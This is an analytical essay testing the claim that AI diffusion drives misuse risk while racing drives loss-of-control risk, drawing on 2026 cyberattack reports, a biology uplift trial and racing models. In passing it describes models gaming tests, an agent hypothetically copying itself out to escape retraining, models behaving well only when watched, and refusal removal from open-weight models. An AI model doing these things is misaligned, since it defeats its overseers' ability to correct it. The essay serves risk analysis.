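# Misuse and Loss-of-Control Risk in AI Diffusion and AI Racing

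## The claim and the terms it uses

AI systems are spreading to more people, firms and countries, which analysts call diffusion. Meanwhile, the leading developers and the states behind them are racing to build the most capable systems because each fears that a rival will get there first. A common claim in AI strategy is that diffusion mainly raises misuse risk and racing mainly raises loss-of-control risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and that nobody can correct or stop them in time.

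This pairing (the mapping, for short) matters because a government could use it to choose which risk to accept. Under the mapping, a country that prioritizes wide use of its AI accepts more misuse, and a country that prioritizes having the best model accepts a higher chance of losing control. If the mapping is wrong, a government that relies on it could misjudge the risks of either strategy.

The argument for the misuse half of the claim is mostly arithmetic. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten million wants to kill a large number of strangers and would try to do it with AI. Among the 5,000 employees of a single laboratory, the expected number of such people is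 0.0005. Among 700 million users, it is 70. Most of the 70 would fail, and a careful company would turn some of them away, but the expected number of such people grows in proportion to the number of users.

Loss of control, the other half of the claim, requires very capable systems built in haste, and it depends little on how many people have access to AI. When a weak system misbehaves, someone fixes it. To escape correction, a system has to be capable enough to hide what it is doing or outpace the people watching it. Such systems will appear first inside a handful of companies, and a single one is enough for a loss of control. The risk then depends on how much checking the developer did beforehand, and a race leaves less time for checking. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, describes a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches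 people across most intellectual work). In the model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

### Diffusion and racing

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on why AI may change society only gradually, distinguishes diffusion from adoption. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which such decisions add up. For judging risk, diffusion also has to cover the spread of the ability to run or build AI systems.

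People can get access to an AI model in two ways. Most use a leading model through a company's service, such as a chatbot. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download them, run the model in private and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies.

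Alibaba's Qwen models have spread by this route. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads and over 180,000 derivative models, and adds that the smaller open models run on laptops and even phones. Further training can also remove behavior that the original developer built in. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, mentions that the American company Perplexity once offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with its censorship removed this way. That use was harmless, but the same technique works just as well for removing a model's refusal to help with weapons. Two countries with the same number of AI users can therefore face quite different misuse risks, depending on how those users get their models.

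A company is racing when it moves faster than it otherwise would for fear of a rival, not when it moves fast because customers are paying. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes a similar shift in policy, in which Trump rescinded an order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies and the White House released an action plan titled "Winning the Race" six months later.

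Countries can compete over diffusion too. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, distinguishes separate US-China races for frontier capability (having the most capable models), for diffusion at home and for diffusion abroad. The mapping uses "racing" only for the contest over frontier capability, so a state that hurries to get AI into its factories is diffusing AI, even if it does so to compete with another country.

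An adoption-first national strategy ranks wide use of the country's AI, at home and abroad, above having the most capable model; a frontier-first strategy does the reverse. China is the usual example of an adoption-first strategy. Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, in a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, describe a Chinese policy that treats AI as an input into production, and an article in War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. These labels describe priorities, and results can lag well behind them. Ding points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

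### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI (Grey and Segerie, 2025), notes that the system may be working exactly as its designers intended. The clearest cases so far involve hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies that indicate criminals and state-associated groups are using AI tools in their cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon.

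Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A minor, familiar example is a model that exploits a loophole in a test to earn the score without doing the task. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. It is misalignment without loss of control, because whoever notices can close the loophole and retrain the model. Control is lost only when the correction fails or nobody makes one.

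In active loss of control, the system resists correction. For example, an AI agent doing research inside a developer's network might find a plan to retrain it and copy itself to an outside server before anyone acts. This example is hypothetical, but models do now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a misaligned model with that ability could behave well only while people were checking.

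In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI systems, out of convenience or to save money, until no one is left who could tell that a system had gone wrong. The systems do not resist control. A tax office, for example, might let AI agents decide appeals and then dismiss the staff who could recognise a bad decision. An experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how much work supervision takes. A team of three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor output. Ding tells the story to show how slowly organisations absorb AI. It also shows how passive loss would begin, with a manager deciding that the weekly cleanup costs too much.

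Existing lists of AI risks tend to separate the two forms. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, has one entry for loss of control to a rogue superintelligence and another for excessive adoption gradually displacing people from decisions. Grey and Segerie likewise classify "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, as a systemic risk and not as misalignment. This separation is reasonable, but if only active loss counts as loss of control, diffusion hardly affects it, and the mapping is half true by definition. The definition given at the start covers both forms because in both, nobody corrects the system in time.

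### Where the claim comes from

Neither of the two texts that stand closest to the mapping states it whole.

Ding supplies the contrast between diffusion and racing. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. Security officials expect a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years, while he expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line. In an interview, the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he reasons that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits come only after it has spread through a whole economy. He says the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had become its biggest diffuser by 1970, and even there the boost to productivity came four decades after the first dynamo. In his view,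 what matters in the long run is "diffusion capacity", the ability to carry a breakthrough from Stanford or Tsinghua to a small business in Iowa or Qinghai.

This whole argument is about growth and national power. The paper's summary mentions neither misuse nor loss of control. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a student fellow's restatement of the case, bases it on influence abroad.

The mapping uses Ding's vocabulary but has little other basis in his work, and when he does discuss risk, he gives more reason to doubt the mapping than to accept it. Replying in his newsletter to a May 2026 paper by the AI developer Anthropic, he doubts that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, which bears on the link from diffusion to misuse. He also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, citing a model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when teams keep their progress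 secret, adding a team increases the danger at low capability but reduces it at higher capability.

The view that AI competition is a marathon also depends partly on how fast AI advances and spreads. Ding grants that AI could depart from the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development, though he thinks that reorganising firms and armies around it would still take time. If he is wrong about that, the competition is a sprint, and rushing is a real danger.

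The second text, *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, comes much closer. simeon_c argues that a developer should race if it fears misuse above all and thinks itself more responsible than its rivals, but that racing increases the risk of accidents, meaning catastrophes that nobody intended.

According to the argument for racing, whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, so a developer that distrusts its competitors will want to build it first. There is also a dangerous period in which many people have AI good enough for bioweapons or massive cyberattacks, but no one has a system strong enough to defend against them. A responsible developer would want to build the defensive system before then. And since users keep finding ways around a model's refusals, the developer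 should release only enough to raise the money it needs, while developing its internal systems as fast as possible.

The argument against racing is that hurried developers choose the easiest fix that works, have no time to understand how their models work internally, and test them less thoroughly for deception. According to the post, this raises the risk of accidents more than the risk of misuse, because a company can limit misuse by restricting access but has no comparable way to limit accidents.

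So simeon_c asserts the link from racing to loss of control outright and assumes the link from access to misuse. But the post contradicts the mapping by treating the effect of racing on misuse as large and favourable, because racing is supposed to prevent misuse. That conclusion holds only if the defensive system arrives before weaker systems spread, and a race may well speed up both. The author wrote the post quickly and professed confidence only in the general claim.

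In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave rough numbers to explain why a developer might race anyway. Because part of the danger would exist whatever one company did, a developer might conclude that racing adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to its own share of the future. A developer who believed this would not consider racing suicidal. Christiano himself thought that if the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, developers need to stop racing, regardless of their individual calculations.

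*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explicitly makes the link that the forum post assumes, warning that the proliferation of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors. (Wang had earlier paid for the advertisement.) The mapping combines this warning with the forum post's worry about haste and omits everything else.

### The four cells

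AI diffusion and AI racing could each affect both misuse risk and loss-of-control risk, which makes four possible effects. Under the mapping, two of these are large and the other two, the cross-effects, are small enough to ignore.

| | Misuse risk | Loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffusion** | Large: more people can turn AI to harm | Small (cross-effect): ordinary users do not have systems capable enough to escape correction |
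| **Racing** | Small (cross-effect): a few developers hold the newest systems and restrict access to them | Large: developers build very capable systems with too little checking |

There is already reason to be suspicious of both small cells. Grey and Segerie class race dynamics as an amplifier that makes every category of risk, including misuse, more likely and more severe. On the diffusion side, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also sees AI competition as partly a marathon, but he expects damaging incidents to become persistent as increasingly autonomous agents enter complex economic and social systems. He includes accidents as well as misuse among the harms.

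To test the mapping, one has to estimate all four effects and then weigh the two risks against each other. In symbols, the change in expected harm from a strategy is

ΔH = S_M (m_D + m_R) + S_L (c_D + c_R)

Here m_D and m_R are the changes in the probability of a misuse catastrophe from the strategy's effects on diffusion and racing, respectively. The corresponding changes for loss of control are c_D and c_R. Any of these four changes can be negative. S_M and S_L are the average harm if a misuse or loss-of-control catastrophe happens, respectively. Under the mapping, m_R and c_D are close to zero.

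The weights can overturn a conclusion that the probabilities alone seem to support. In an invented example, wider diffusion adds two percentage points to the chance of a misuse disaster that kills a million people, and a hundredth of a point to the chance of a loss of control that kills all eight billion. By probability, diffusion "mainly" raises misuse risk, because that increase is 200 times larger. By expected deaths, the misuse effect adds 20,000 and the neglected cross-effect on loss of control adds 800,000, so the much smaller change in probability decides the comparison.

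The four changes are not independent either. A model developed in a race this year may later be free to download, and Masoud observes that when progress is fast and copying is easy, accumulating computing power gives a temporary advantage at best. Some of the misuse that seems to result from diffusion would then belong in the racing row.

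## Estimating how wider access raises misuse risk

Wider access makes AI available to more people who want to do harm with it, but few of them carry out an attack. Most never try. Safeguards such as refusals, filters and account checks stop some of those who do, and most of the rest fail for ordinary reasons. Estimating misuse risk requires a number for each of these steps.

### From access to attacks

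The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the product of the steps:

A = N × i × t × (1 − s) × q

Here N is the number of people with access, i is the share of them who want to carry out the attack, and t is the share of that group that tries in a given year. Safeguards stop a share s of the attempts, and each remaining attempt succeeds with probability q.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million people have access and one in 10 million of them (10 people) wants to carry out an attack meant to kill many people. If 10% of them try in a given year, there is one attempt a year. With a 1% chance of success and no safeguards, that gives 0.01 successes a year, or one a century on average. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts reduce this to 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

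An expected number this small almost equals the probability of at least one success in the year. The chain therefore gives an estimate of m_D, the change in the probability of a misuse catastrophe due to diffusion, if these people had no access before and would have failed without it.

The inputs are guesses. If i, t and q could each be ten times too high or too low, the figure without safeguards could be anywhere from one success in 100,000 years to ten a year, which is too wide a range for any government to plan around. The chain is more useful for comparisons, because many of the unknowns cancel. For example, doubling the number of people with intent doubles the expected attacks, whatever the true number is.

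N is the number of people who could use a model, whether or not they do. Once a capable model is available to anyone with a phone, further adoption by factories and hospitals adds few new attackers, because someone planning an attack does not need an employer to adopt AI first. Misuse risk therefore rises most when access first opens up, and scaling the risk with the number of weekly users exaggerates the effect of later growth.

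Access and capability multiply. The table keeps the invented values for intent and attempts, assumes no safeguards, and varies the other two numbers.

| People with access | 0.1% chance of success | 1% chance of success | 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00001 a year | 0.0001 a year | 0.001 a year |
| 100 million | 0.001 a year | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year |
| 1 billion | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year | 1 a year |

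Start from the middle cell, at 0.01 successes a year. Ten times as many people with access would add 0.09, and so would a tenfold rise in the chance of success. Both changes together add 0.99, and over four-fifths of that increase exists only because they happen together. Giving a weak model to a billion people does little harm, and so does a dangerous model that stays with a few vetted users. The misuse half of the mapping is therefore incomplete as it stands, since diffusion multiplies a capability that someone at the frontier had to build first. (How long a capability takes to become widely available, the capability lag, depends partly on racing.)

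A single success rate also hides how much attackers differ. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time horizon. For example, suppose nine of the ten people with intent are novices with a 0.1% chance of success, and the tenth is a trained biologist with a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%, but the biologist accounts for 91% of the expected successes. Safeguards that stop all nine novices but miss the biologist would stop 90% of attempts but only 9% of expected successes. The drop from 0.01 to 0.001 in the worked example holds only if safeguards catch skilled and unskilled attackers equally often.

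### Marginal risk

Some attackers would succeed without AI. Textbooks, search engines and video tutorials are older than chatbots, and the standard objection to estimates like the one above is that they charge all of the harm to the model. What matters for a decision about access is marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the degree to which a model raises risk beyond what is already within reach. In the chain, that means replacing the chance of success with a difference:

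Added attacks a year = N × i × t × (1 − s) × (q₁ − q₀)

An attacker's chance of success is q₁ with the model and q₀ with only other tools, so the uplift is q₁ − q₀. People blocked by the safeguards still have chance q₀, so they add no risk beyond what existed without the model. If the attackers in the worked example would have had a 0.7% chance without AI, the model adds about 0.003 successes a year rather than 0.01.

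This version assumes that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged. It is reasonable to assume that intent stays the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to raise their speed, scale and efficiency. The share of people with intent who try is more likely to change, because someone who has long wanted to do something terrible may start once a chatbot makes the project look feasible, even if it is not.

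### Uplift in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Because the control group could still search and watch videos, the difference between the groups estimates what AI adds to those resources, which is what people who raise the marginal-risk objection ask to see measured.

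The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen such conversations.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference.

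After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI hurts) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Dividing the 1% in the worked example by 1.4 gives the 0.7% used above for attackers without AI. The 0.7% is only an illustration, because the trial measured laboratory tasks, not attacks.

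The effect was small partly because the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which a novice could not easily detect. Their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were good, but much laboratory skill is physical, and a demonstration teaches it better than text does. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less confident that the models were helping.

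"No significant difference" is weak evidence here, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result still makes a very large uplift for novices unlikely, at least with those models.

The study's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, and the newest model they used came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

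The trial also provides no evidence about skilled attackers, who may matter most. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, though this does not establish that it would. Still, an expert can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask for another, so an error that sets a novice back a month may delay an expert by only an afternoon.

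For biology, then, the measured uplift is small and uncertain, and the measurement is more than a year old. The trial gave only one of two groups access, so it isolates the effect on capability, q₁ − q₀. It cannot measure how many people outside the laboratory would want to attempt misuse.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks comes from field observations rather than a trial, and it suggests a larger effect. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributes the rise to attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run an intrusion largely on its own. Security teams originally built such software to test their own defenses. Attackers combine it with cheap, capable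 open-weight models, or with closed models they buy access to from illegal resellers.

The same agency insisted that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that a typical attacker already had the individual tools the AI agents use. The agents therefore add close to zero to the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But the frameworks still add risk by increasing the number of attempts, because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

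The chain needs a small adjustment for cyberattacks, because a hacker can try many targets a day, while a person planning a biological attack might try once in a decade. Suppose a hacker tries 10 organizations a month by hand and gets into 1% of them, which is about one break-in every ten months. With software that tries 1,000 organizations a month at the same 1% success rate, the same person breaks into 10 a month.

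The British account is the most informative evidence from that autumn about access. Open models and resold accounts both let people get AI that a careful company would not have given them. Capability matters too, since a model has to be good enough to run the software. But attacks on old, known weaknesses do not need the best model, and in an earlier assessment the NCSC expected that by 2027 AI-enabled tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

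Companies in Japan must report a breach to the privacy regulator within days of discovering it, so actual counts are available there. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports fewer than 200 unauthorized-access incidents a month from April through June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 in September. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in the first 16 days of October.

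It is unclear how much of the jump comes from AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that people think AI tools were likely behind many of the breaches. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office says attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). One attack on a cloud provider can also set off reports from many of its customers, so the 830 reports may reflect far fewer separate attacks. On the other hand, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The counts are good evidence that something changed in October, but they cannot separate the effects of wider access from those of better models, or establish on their own that AI was the cause.

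The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of December 5, is firmer about AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI. The FBI says attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors, but it gives no figures and names no victims. Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" such attacks.

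The history of Artex, a framework that both the FBI and the NCSC single out, shows how little withdrawing a tool achieves once copies are in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the warning, reports that the tool was released as open-source software in July and that attackers were abusing it within weeks. The code-hosting site GitHub stopped carrying it on October 8. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of criminals. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so this is misuse rather than loss of control.

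Two AI models have now solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a practice network built without deliberate flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, attributes the change in risk to the progress of frontier models. An attacker with a cheap model and a free framework can exploit weaknesses a careless company left open. The test result suggests that a company that made no obvious mistake could also be at risk once attackers can get models this capable.

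These incidents are good evidence that wider access leads to more attacks, but weaker evidence of how bad the worst attack will be. None of them is a misuse catastrophe of the kind that m_D measures. Leaked customer records are a real harm, but a government can learn only a limited amount from them about the chance of a hospital network or power grid failing for weeks.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

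In the worked example, safeguards reduce the risk tenfold. For an open-weight model, that reduction is hard to achieve.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can get around the safeguards on open-weight models. Many of a company's safeguards are separate programs that inspect what goes into a model and what comes out, and someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them off. Further training can also remove refusals, and people have already published thousands of open-weight text models altered for this purpose. Enough further training will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

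Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once one person has made an altered copy, others can download it without doing that work themselves. They also note that ordinary further training can weaken safeguards, even with no bad intent. The warning comes partly from an AI developer, since the framework is a joint project of the Chinese company Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI.

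Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the earlier version for everyone. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Without seeing how those copies are used, the developer also cannot estimate s, the share of attempts that its safeguards stop.

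Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and skill. These requirements give some protection, but they protect least against well-resourced attackers, who are the most likely to succeed, and they do not apply to smaller models.

An open-weight model can also make safeguards on closed models less effective at reducing overall risk. In the earlier example, the closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, leaving 0.001 successes a year. If one attacker in five can run an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards, those attackers contribute 0.002 successes a year and the other four-fifths contribute 0.0008, for a total of 0.0028. The risk nearly triples even though the closed model's safeguards work as well as before.

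Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Further training can't unlock knowledge the model never learned, though an attacker could still try to teach it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but also one in which a filtering method had little effect on gpt-oss. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it removes a whole scientific field. Filtering is harder for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to defend it.

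Even an effective filter on training data may reduce risk less than it seems to. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. The model now fails twice as often. But if the developer's previous model scored 30%, the new one still gained 50 points instead of 60, so the filter canceled only a sixth of one generation's progress. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model can learn dangerous skills from training data that looks harmless.

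Marginal risk comparisons are easy to misuse. Developers often justify an open release by comparing the new model with what people can already download. The comparison looked reassuring for gpt-oss. Zhang reports that the model scored close to the leading Chinese open-weight models on a test of hands-on biology knowledge, and only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

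The baseline for the comparison rises with each release. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous one, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer's decision, given what others have done. But a government choosing a strategy that will encourage many releases has to count the total increase, measured against a baseline unaffected by its policy.

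### AI in the hands of defenders

The chain so far includes only attackers' access to AI. Wider access also gives AI to the people who find and repair software flaws, and if they gain more than attackers do, m_D could be negative for cyberattacks. According to Tse and colleagues, one benefit of open weights is that defenders can run and adapt the models on their own systems instead of depending on a few companies.

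The head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in October.

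AI systems could still find software flaws faster than people fix them. Suppose an AI system reports 5,000 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they have fixed 200, or 4%. Even those fixes would protect only the users who install them. The 4% figure would make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because recent reports take time to address and a flaw known only to its maintainers harms nobody. But the flaw becomes dangerous when an attacker with a similar model finds it too, which is more likely as good models spread.

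British officials said in early November that experts had not yet seen the exploitation of flaws rise to match their discovery. That may change, because if attackers exploit even a constant share of known flaws, doubling the number of known flaws will double the number exploited.

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Jeffrey Ding doubts that it favors attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks it does, at least in the short term, because automated defense is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker needs only one way in and loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender has to cover every way in, and a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same harm as an attack. The NCSC's guidance, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from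 the premise that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

Chismon's view seems the better one for now, but it depends on conditions that could change. Current attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Defenders therefore have plenty of room to improve, mainly in organizations that have neglected the basics for years. If AI triples the number of attempts, defenders must cut each attempt's chance of success by two-thirds just to keep the number of break-ins the same.

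The argument that wide access to AI protects people is much stronger for hacking than for pathogens. A software fix can reach millions of machines in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Defenders against a pathogen could therefore be slow to catch up even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally.

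## How racing can raise loss-of-control risk

When a developer finds a worrying behavior in a new model, it can stop and investigate, but the delay could let a rival release first. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of losing control of the model from 2% to 1%. For a developer with no competitors, the testing delays income by three months. A developer with a close rival also runs, say, a 20% risk of coming second, so it may release at once. The rival faces the same choice. If both skip the testing, neither gets ahead of the other, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of its model instead of 1%.

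How far this goes depends mainly on how much worse it is to come second than to come first.

### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

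The maximum µ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions overtakes any rival that keeps them if µ is 0.1, but rarely can if µ is 10.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

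Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen the same safety level s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. An extra win is worth s to that team, because its own AI succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth nothing to it. The expected gain is therefore 0.01 × s. But the team's AI is also one point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams cut safety until they reach 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, whereas a team with no rival would choose complete safety.

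For n teams, the same steps give a safety level of s = µ/(en) whenever that is below 1, and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(en). With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

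| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. But when enmity is moderate, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

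Jeffrey Ding points out that an extra team can reduce the danger in this model, but this happens only where the danger is already small, and where the danger is large, more teams increase it. With enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, five teams are safer than two only once µ exceeds about 3.8, when the risk with two teams has already fallen to about 5%.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e. The danger in the model comes mostly from assuming that only the first AI matters and that coming second is about as bad as a disaster. A government that thinks losing to its rival would be unpleasant but survivable has an enmity well below 1.

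### Whether a bigger disaster slows the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a terrible disaster may not make both sides hold back, because each side would suffer the disaster even if the other caused it.

In Tan's model, two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost I to deploy. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

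Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose the AGI is safe with probability 80%, the prize is 50, the disaster costs 400, deployment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 50 and the follower expects to lose 80, so each player would rather lead. If the disaster costs 800 instead, the expected losses are 130 and 160, and leading is still better by 30.

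The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 112.5, and it widens as the disaster gets worse. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that does not attack normally survives.

This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes all. In the example, if the follower could expect more than 37.5% of the prize, both players would prefer to follow. Tan also assumes that the rival will advance, reasoning that the race is already under way. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, each player would get zero instead of losing 50, so both would wait.

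A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger incentive to lead. If it believes the rival's AGI would be safe only 70% of the time, its loss from following rises from 80 to 120, and the advantage of leading grows from 30 to 70. This is simeon_c's argument for a responsible developer to race, and both rivals can believe that they are the more careful one.

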